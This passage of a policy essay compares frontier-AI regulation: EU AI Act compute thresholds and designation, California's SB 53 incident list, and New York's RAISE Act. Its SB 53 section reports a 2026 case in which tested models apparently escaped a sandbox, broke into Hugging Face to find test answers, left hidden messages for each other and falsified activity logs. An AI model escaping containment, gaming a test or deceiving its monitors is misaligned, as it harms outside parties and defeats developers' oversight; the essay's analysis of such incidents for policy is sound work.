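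It is less clear exactly what the developer must show. Article 52 seems to allow only the argument that the model is safe despite its high-impact capabilities. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* describes a further ground, that the model lacks such capabilities. This ground becomes more useful as the best models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold for the presumption, could be far behind the frontier.

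On either ground, a developer that notifies before training has no test results, so it can hardly support a claim about what the finished model will do. SB 1047's early exemption for models without hazardous abilities had the same problem. Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to act first, by designating the model as having systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission can also consider how many people and businesses use the model, how autonomously it works, and what tools it has access to. The Commission states in its FAQ on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Act does not specify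 how much weight each criterion carries. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The threshold determines who has to act when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, one with 9 × 10^24 operations and the other with 1.1 × 10^25. The developer of the second model must meet the full duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. The developer of the first will probably avoid them unless it admits that its model matches the frontier or the Commission makes the case for designating it. Classification alone does not halt either model, though the Commission can separately order corrective measures.

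### The powers in use

The Commission's AI Office could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the companies, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties.

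By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any designation of a model below the threshold or any successful rebuttal, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. So there is little evidence yet of how strong a rebuttal must be or how the Commission weighs the Annex XIII criteria. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more.

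The Commission now has better ways to test capabilities directly. A 2026 implementing regulation lets it demand access to a model's source code and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logs of what the evaluators did. This keeps the developer from seeing the test questions, which makes it harder to train its next model to pass them.

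The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July, but the European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original figure of 10^25. The Commission could have changed the figure without new legislation through a *delegated act*, a rule it makes under a power the legislature has given it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art.

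In October 2025, the Commission's research centre published six studies on classifying models, including work on compute thresholds, benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the compute threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Others think the threshold has to fall over time.

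### Why a fixed number covers too little

Researchers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take, after *t* years,

C / g^t.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. That is below both the European and American thresholds, though the ability is just as dangerous as before.

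*g* is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives published estimates from 3 to 60 a year. The table starts from an ability that takes 10^26 operations and includes *g* = 10, which is within that range.

| Yearly factor *g* | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |
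| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | About 7 months |

The compute needed for a given ability probably can't keep falling by a factor of 60 a year for three years. If it did, an ability that once took 10^25 operations would take less than a hundredth of the 7.5 × 10^22 that the Commission calculates for a small model with 3.8 billion parameters. But even the lowest estimate, g = 3, is a problem for a fixed threshold. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 would take about 7.7 × 10^23 by December 2026. In late 2028 it would fall below 10^23, the level the Commission uses as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

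The cost of training a model with a given ability falls even faster than the compute needed, because chips also improve. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year and the price of compute halves every two years, training a model with the same ability costs about $92,000 three years later. Many more people can afford that, including people no regulator is watching.

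A government can respond by lowering the threshold, but Barnett points out that this has limits. As the compute needed to train a dangerous model shrinks, developers can use small clusters of chips that nobody monitors. If a single consumer chip were enough, no compute threshold could be enforced in practice.

### Why the same number covers too much

Ansari estimates that frontier training compute has historically doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. Growth has not been that steady for every company, as GPT-5's smaller training run showed, but over several years the largest runs grow far past any fixed threshold.

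When the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At least as many would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. With 200 models, the AI Office's current safety team would have more than five per staff member.

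Developers of less advanced models could in principle rebut the presumption, but each would have to prepare a file for the Commission to judge. The Act describes such exemptions as exceptional, yet seeking them would become routine for most of the industry.

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 operations, and training a model with the ability that worries regulators most takes the same amount. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), a threshold that tracks it has to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 operations in three years. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year, a threshold that tracks them has to rise to 6.4 × 10^27 over the same period. The second threshold would then be more than 1,700 times the first, so no single threshold could track both.

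This explains why informed people recommend moving the threshold in opposite directions. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, so the threshold must fall as training such a model takes less compute. Erben and colleagues' figure of 10^26 would raise the European threshold, bringing it closer to the largest training runs. The wording of the AI Act mostly favours a higher threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly notes that the most advanced models at any time may bring new risks.

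There is a reasonable case for following the frontier, because new abilities appear there first, before defenders have had time to prepare. Software companies, for instance, may use the newest models to find and fix weaknesses before cheaper models can exploit them. This head start is less reassuring for biological weapons, since a vaccine or a stockpile of protective equipment can take years to arrange, and models that run on a personal computer may catch up in less than a year.

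If the Commission raised the threshold, it would have to rely more on designation to cover dangerous smaller models. It would first have to find them, which is difficult when their developers do not think they need to notify anyone. Designation also requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model with an old but dangerous ability might not qualify once the most advanced models had improved, unless the Commission could show an equivalent impact. The Commission's 2024 document recognises that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach or through *scaffolding*, software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

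### Compute spent on answers

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to stay below a compute threshold, one of which is to train a model less and have it compute more when it runs. Computing more at that stage weakens the threshold even when nobody is trying to stay below it, because newer "reasoning" models, as Maldonado notes, do much of their computing while they answer.

None of the laws counts the computation a model uses to answer customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of the three addresses it. The American state laws also refer only to training. The AI Act does count the same operations toward its total when a model uses them to generate training data.

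Adding these operations to the total would not solve the problem, because they would barely change it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an ordinary answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10^14. Someone who wants help with a very hard problem might have the model make 1,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each. That takes 2 × 10^19 operations, which is 100,000 times as many as the ordinary answer but only about two millionths of what the training took.

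A law that counted all computation, including what a model uses to answer questions, would mostly cover popular models, because ordinary use would quickly push them over the threshold. If 100 million people each asked ten simple questions a day, the model would pass 10^25 operations in two days. To cover dangerous use, the law would have to be based on how much computation the developer allows for a single task and what the model can do with it. The developer may not know either, because customers can build their own scaffolding or run an openly released model on their own chips.

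Barnett notes that the problem would be more limited if reaching a dangerous level of ability took so much computation per task that only large clusters could supply it, because governments could monitor those clusters. But a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training may need only a few to run. Whether heavy use can go undetected will depend on the task and on how fast an attacker needs the answer.

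### Updating, relative thresholds and capability tests

The simplest remedy for an outdated compute threshold is to change it regularly. Article 51 lets the Commission do this, but as Ansari observes, it contains no formula for automatic adjustment. It also sets no timetable, whereas California requires a yearly review. Leaving the timing open lets the Commission wait for good evidence, but also lets it put off an unpopular decision. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would allow only increases, so the threshold could be raised to exempt outdated models but could not be lowered if a dangerous ability came to need less compute.

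Developers lose some certainty when the threshold can change. A company might plan a run of 8 × 10^24 operations to stay under the European threshold and then find, halfway through, that the Commission has cut it to 5 × 10^24. A notice period would help, but it would also keep the old threshold in force for longer. A formula fixed in advance would be more predictable, but a formula for lowering the threshold needs a value for *g*, and after three years the estimates of 3 and 60 lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of 8,000. A formula for raising the threshold would be safer to write because the growth of the largest runs is easier to observe.

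Legislators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. The number of covered models would then not grow merely because the whole industry had scaled up. It would still grow if many companies caught up with the leader, but that would reflect a real increase in the number of models at the frontier.

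A relative threshold makes each developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 is covered. If a competitor then completes a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the smaller model is no longer covered. Companies also keep their compute figures secret, and Ansari points out that regulators rely on what companies report and have no independent technical way to check it. The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty by publishing one figure each January, based on the notifications it receives and valid for a year. Developers could then plan around a definite number, but only until the next January, which is a short time for a company deciding how many chips to buy.

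Maldonado prefers a definition based on capabilities. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models, to define the abilities relevant to the risks and update the definition regularly. This definition could cover models trained with little compute and models that use a lot of compute per answer, because tests can measure a model's abilities regardless of how much compute it used. It would also exclude large models that lack the relevant abilities.

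A capability test is the least certain of these options for developers, who would know whether the law covered a model only after paying to train it. The result would also depend on which tests evaluators ran and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as "frontier", and that developers make undisclosed choices about when to stop testing. The European Commission used compute in its guidelines because it did not consider it feasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose.

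A capability definition can also become outdated if it compares models with each other, as the AI Act's does. A model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus might match the best models this year and be far behind them in three years, even though it can still help just as much. A test for that ability would still identify the model, but someone has to think of the ability and design the test beforehand.

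## California's SB 53: a defined incident list and the hack it did not cover

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Announcing it on 29 September 2025, the California Governor's Office (2025) said it built on the California Report, which Newsom had commissioned after the veto. The Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report certain incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act imposes no duty of reasonable care and gives no official the power to stop a release.

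The Act sorts developers with two numbers. One is 10^26 operations, the threshold at which a general-purpose model becomes a frontier model. The definitions, which CounselStack reproduces, count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the total. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward.) A developer can therefore no longer train a model to just below the threshold and leave later fine-tuning out of the total, a route that SB 1047 left open. Distillation still seems to be a way round the threshold, because training a student model on a teacher's outputs does not modify the teacher.

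The other number is revenue. A company becomes a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. When Newsom signed the Act, five Bay Area companies passed both thresholds, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with danger. A startup with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train the world's most capable model and have only the lighter duties.

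Every frontier developer has to report incidents, whatever its revenue. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers. Smaller developers do not face that penalty.

Under the Act's reporting section (also on CounselStack), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines apply only to events that fit the Act's definition of a critical safety incident.

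### Four kinds of incident

Legislators listed four kinds of event that developers must report, rather than asking them to report anything that seriously raised the risk of a catastrophe. They narrowed the list late in the process. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed an earlier version of the bill that had the same four kinds of event with fewer conditions.

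| Kind of incident | Key words of the Act | Must someone die or suffer injury? | July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Yes | No injury needed |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Not necessarily, since property damage above $1 billion also counts | Similar, but with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of 50 |
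| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes | Damage to money or property was enough |
| Deception | The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No need to show increased risk |

Deception does not count as an incident if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often test whether they can provoke a model into deceiving them, and the exception spares them from reporting every test in which it does.

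The Act defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

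These conditions can produce odd results. A developer has to report a model that escapes its control and breaks someone's finger, but probably not one that escapes and steals $900 million from a bank, because nobody is hurt and the loss is below $1 billion. The July draft would have counted the theft. It also added up the damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the Act treats each incident separately, so eighty thefts of $20 million each could all fall outside the list even though they total $1.6 billion.

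The condition on stolen weights is probably more dangerous. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. Yet the developer does not have to report the theft until someone is killed or injured, perhaps months later, when a warning is of little use. According to the newspaper, an amendment of 5 September 2025 added this condition. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, objected that the theft of weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. New York's bill at the time covered events that had not yet caused harm.

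The 24-hour rule has the same problem. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and every kind except deception requires that some harm has already happened. In an analysis of the September version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said that developers who discovered that their model had helped develop a biological weapon, for example, would have to report it to law enforcement immediately. The committee seems to have read the list as wider than it is. The Act does not clearly cover that case, because there may be no death, injury or damage until somebody uses the weapon.

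### Who can change the definitions

Starting in 2027, the July draft would have let the Attorney General redefine by regulation which developers the law covered. The Attorney General would have had to consider how early a developer could know whether the law applied to it, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Only new legislation could have extended the law to smaller or less advanced developers.

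The legislature removed this power before passing the bill. The committee's September analysis lists the removal among thirteen changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

In place of the Attorney General's power, the Act requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department may propose criteria other than compute and revenue, such as a model's capabilities, but only the legislature can adopt them.

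The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, had recommended more flexibility. In a passage that the committee quotes, they agreed with earlier researchers that "a single threshold metric is inadequate", because AI systems pose different kinds of risk. They pointed to the EU AI Act, which also lets the regulator designate models below the compute threshold. The report advised lawmakers to create mechanisms for updating the figures and for replacing whichever metrics they chose.

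A yearly recommendation is a weak version of such a mechanism because it takes effect only if the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. Companies can lobby against the change, as they did in 2025.

The review also does not cover the list of incidents. The department advises only on which models and developers the Act should cover, and the Attorney General's power in the July draft had the same limit. Neither version let an official add a new kind of incident, and neither set a date for reconsidering the list.

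### The hack and the four definitions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and the models apparently broke in to look for the test's answers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this was one of the first publicly known cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own.

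Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement explains which conditions the hack failed to meet, so we have to infer the reasons by comparing the published facts with the Act.

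Nobody has reported a death or an injury from the hack, which rules out the law's categories for theft of weights and loss of control, since both require physical harm. OpenAI did lose control of its models in the ordinary sense, because they were allowed to hack inside the test but not to leave it or attack another company.

The hack also does not appear to qualify as a catastrophe. A cyberattack without human oversight is a listed type of incident, but the damage would have to exceed $1 billion if nobody died. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down, and nobody seems to have estimated the damage at anywhere near that amount.

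The deception clause comes much closer to covering the hack, because it requires no injury. METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, investigated the hack with another research group, Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that METR found the models had left hidden messages for each other and falsified parts of their activity logs. A model that falsifies its logs is probably using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's monitoring.

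The Act's exception for evaluations probably does not apply to OpenAI's test, although KQED reports that the Act expressly excludes that kind of evaluation. The exception covers an evaluation designed to bring out "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that a hacking test prompts models to evade monitoring, since hackers usually try to avoid detection. But the models were evading OpenAI's own monitoring, which was outside the task they had been given.

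The remaining requirement is that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state could argue that it did, because the models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which are two of the listed routes to catastrophe. It could add that if models can do this for a test score, later models might do it to a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI could argue that breaking into one technology company falls far short of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, and that the hack revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. The Act does not specify how large an increase is "material" or what to compare it with.

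The state's conclusion is easy to defend for three kinds of incident and debatable for deception. The deception item is closer to a standard than to a bright-line rule, even though it is part of a defined list. To penalise OpenAI for failing to report, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the models' deception had shown a materially higher risk, which is harder to prove than a death.

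The July 2025 draft would probably have required a report of the hack. It covered deception without requiring evidence of increased catastrophic risk, so the falsified logs could have been enough. It also covered loss of control that caused damage to "rights in money or property", and a company that has to investigate and repair a break-in can reasonably claim such damage. The conditions that legislators added in September 2025 therefore made more difference than their choice of a list over an open standard.

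### Whether the list failed

Soon after the hack, in July, Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful", though he did not consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack because it had several ways for the state to get involved. He is probably right, since that bill would have required a report when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including when a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested. But OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the hack increased the risk, so the same dispute could have arisen.

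The Act's defenders can say it worked as written. A developer can usually find out quickly whether anybody has died, and an emergency office can concentrate on grave harm without sorting through every failed test. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Reason Foundation commentary that does not concern the hack, praises the Act for responding to demonstrated risks over hypothetical ones. Hugging Face and OpenAI also told the public about the hack within days. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

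This is a reasonable defence if reporting is meant to alert the state to emergencies, but the Act's designers also wanted it to produce evidence. Woodside described the Act's transparency requirements as "evidence-generating policy" that would help lawmakers decide what to regulate next. The California Report recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users to gather as much evidence as possible. For that purpose, an incident in which a model does something alarming but hurts nobody is especially useful, because lawmakers can learn from it before anyone is harmed.

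Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the Act passed. Legislators therefore seem to have knowingly set the thresholds above anything that had happened by then. That makes the state's decision on the hack less surprising, but it also means the Act could produce little evidence until something much worse happened.

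Voluntary disclosure did not fully replace a report to the state. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. If the Act had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by about early August. Instead, the Attorney General opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

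The hack also had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion and published an account of it before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI could hardly have kept the event secret for long. If a model escapes its controls without leaving the developer's own network, people outside the company may never find out. Mission Local reports that companies have since disclosed other incidents, including some at Anthropic and Meta, and that SB 53 did not cover those either.

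A wider list would bring more reports, though the state might still be able to read them all properly. In a lawsuit over the hack, California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if each of the five large developers had 80 such incidents a year, the state would receive only 400 reports, or about eight a week. If developers also had to report every minor attempt by a model to get around a restriction, the state could receive many thousands of reports and would need a way to pick out the serious ones.

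### Deciding that an event does not count

A developer can game a list of reportable incidents more easily than a compute threshold, because it only has to classify an event differently rather than build a different model. This kind of under-reporting is also hard to detect.

SB 53 gives developers several reasons to decide that an event does not qualify as a reportable incident. A developer must explain in its report why the incident qualifies, so in a case of deception it must state in writing that its model showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services can pass it to the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. If the developer decides that the event does not qualify, it submits nothing and the office has nothing to review.

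The penalty does little to change this. If a developer sees a one-in-five chance that the state would discover an unreported incident and prove that it qualified, the expected penalty is at most $200,000, a fifth of the $1 million maximum. If the developer fears that a report would lead to delays and lawsuits costing $10 million, it saves money by staying silent. The $10 million maximum in the earlier draft would have raised the expected penalty only to $2 million. For the smallest company that counts as large, with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

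Companies can also under-report in good faith. Staff who must decide whether their own model's behaviour "materially" increased a risk are likely to have the same self-serving bias as the mock litigants Korobkin describes. That bias has less scope to affect their answer when the only question is whether someone died.

A developer may also fail to discover an incident. The 15-day period starts only on discovery, so a developer that monitors its models carelessly will have fewer incidents to report. The Act requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but it does not set a minimum level of monitoring.

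Outsiders have few ways to check compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the Act for having no systematic way to verify it, so that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the Act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group could examine a public release, but an unreported incident may leave no public record.

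Whistleblowers could fill some of this gap, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed their protection. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it excludes contractors. An engineer on another team who noticed a model tampering with its logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, but a developer does not violate SB 53's reporting duty by failing to report an event that is not on the list.

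Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have told the state about the hack. The Office of Emergency Services may review such reports but does not have to. Starting in 2027, it must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the first summary contains no incidents, legislators will not know whether no serious incidents happened or companies failed to report them. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

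### Attempts to fill the gap

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Chen (2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*) quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) links the change of position to the hack.

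OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Compulsory monitoring would make incidents harder for a company to miss. But unless the legislature also changed the incident list, a company could detect a break-in that injured nobody and still have no duty to report it. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal might also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle more with the cost.

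OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing most bills that year, and the four definitions do not appear to have changed since. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A governor's order cannot amend a statute, so the list did not change. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of the definitions the Department of Technology reviews each year, but the review does not cover the list of incidents. After the hack, members of Congress introduced several bills, including the FRONTIER Act.

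Some of the people who developed California's approach also see a need for better reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 a critical first step and advises on how to implement it. Ziosi wrote it with twelve colleagues, three of whom, Scott Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had worked on the California Report. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it treats sorting that information as one of the state's main early decisions. If the state widens the list of incidents without a good way to sort reports, it may overlook the important ones, but better sorting cannot help with incidents that companies never report.

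California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has meanwhile turned to older, more open-ended laws. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or comfort. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

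These laws can apply to the hack even though nobody was injured, because neither contains a list of qualifying AI incidents. But Bonta filed the suit four months after the hack became public, and the state still has to prove its allegations. It is asking for money and a court order to stop OpenAI's risky activities. A report under SB 53 would have provided neither remedy, but it could have given the state an account of the hack within 15 days of its discovery.

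## New York's RAISE Act: an open incident standard replaced by a defined one

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The act's definition of a reportable incident was much more open than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but she had already agreed with legislators to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with a version that copies most of California's definitions.

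The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after signing. On a literal reading, it was in force for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, though nobody seems to have tried to enforce it.

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with its replacement, the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

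| | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million, plus some models distilled from these | General-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Companies with the full duties | More than $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
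| Ban on releasing a model | Yes, if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Events to report | Critical harm, or one of four kinds of event giving "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk | California's four kinds of incident |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
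| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to make rules | None | New office |

### Models, companies and distillation

The original act already used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, though Wiley lists the threshold among the amendment's additions. The original combined it with the $100 million cost test from SB 1047. The amendment dropped the cost test, which slightly widened coverage to include models that meet the compute threshold but cost less than $100 million to train.

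The test for companies changed more. The original placed all its duties on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. An investor-funded startup would have had those duties once it had spent that much. Under the amended Act, as in California, the same startup has only the lighter duties until its yearly revenue passes $500 million, and it faces no penalty under the Act for breaching them.

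The original version also covered some models distilled from a larger one. If the larger "teacher" model was above both thresholds, the "student" counted as a frontier model once its final training run cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold. New York's clause would have covered a student that cost $10.5 million to train, while SB 1047 probably would not have.

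The clause had gaps. It applied only to students of a full-sized frontier model, so a developer could have escaped the law by distilling the student again. The student also had to be smaller than its teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which a developer could dispute. Because every duty depended on having spent $100 million, a company that copied a competitor's model for $10.5 million would have had no duties until it had done so ten times. The clause would have mattered most for a leading developer that kept its largest model private and sold the student.

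The amended Act has no distillation clause, so developers can avoid the threshold the same way they can in California. If a student model trained with less than 10^26 operations escapes its developer's control, the Act requires no report.

### The ban on unreasonable risk

The original version barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a crime that the model committed without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing and complying with the law, so a company could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only in its own business.

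The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this ban under "strict liability", which normally means a defendant is liable no matter how careful it was. The label is partly right, since the ban depended on the risk rather than the developer's efforts to reduce it. But a court would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, probably based on the same kind of contested test results that SB 1047 would have produced.

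Under the original Act, no official could have stopped a release directly, but the Attorney General could have sued for a penalty or an injunction. The amendment removed the ban, and its enforcement section mentions only penalties. ARI had contrasted the original with California's law, under which a company could publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks. New York's law now has much the same weakness, because large developers must follow their own frameworks but the Act does not say how good a framework has to be. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical.

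### "Demonstrable evidence"

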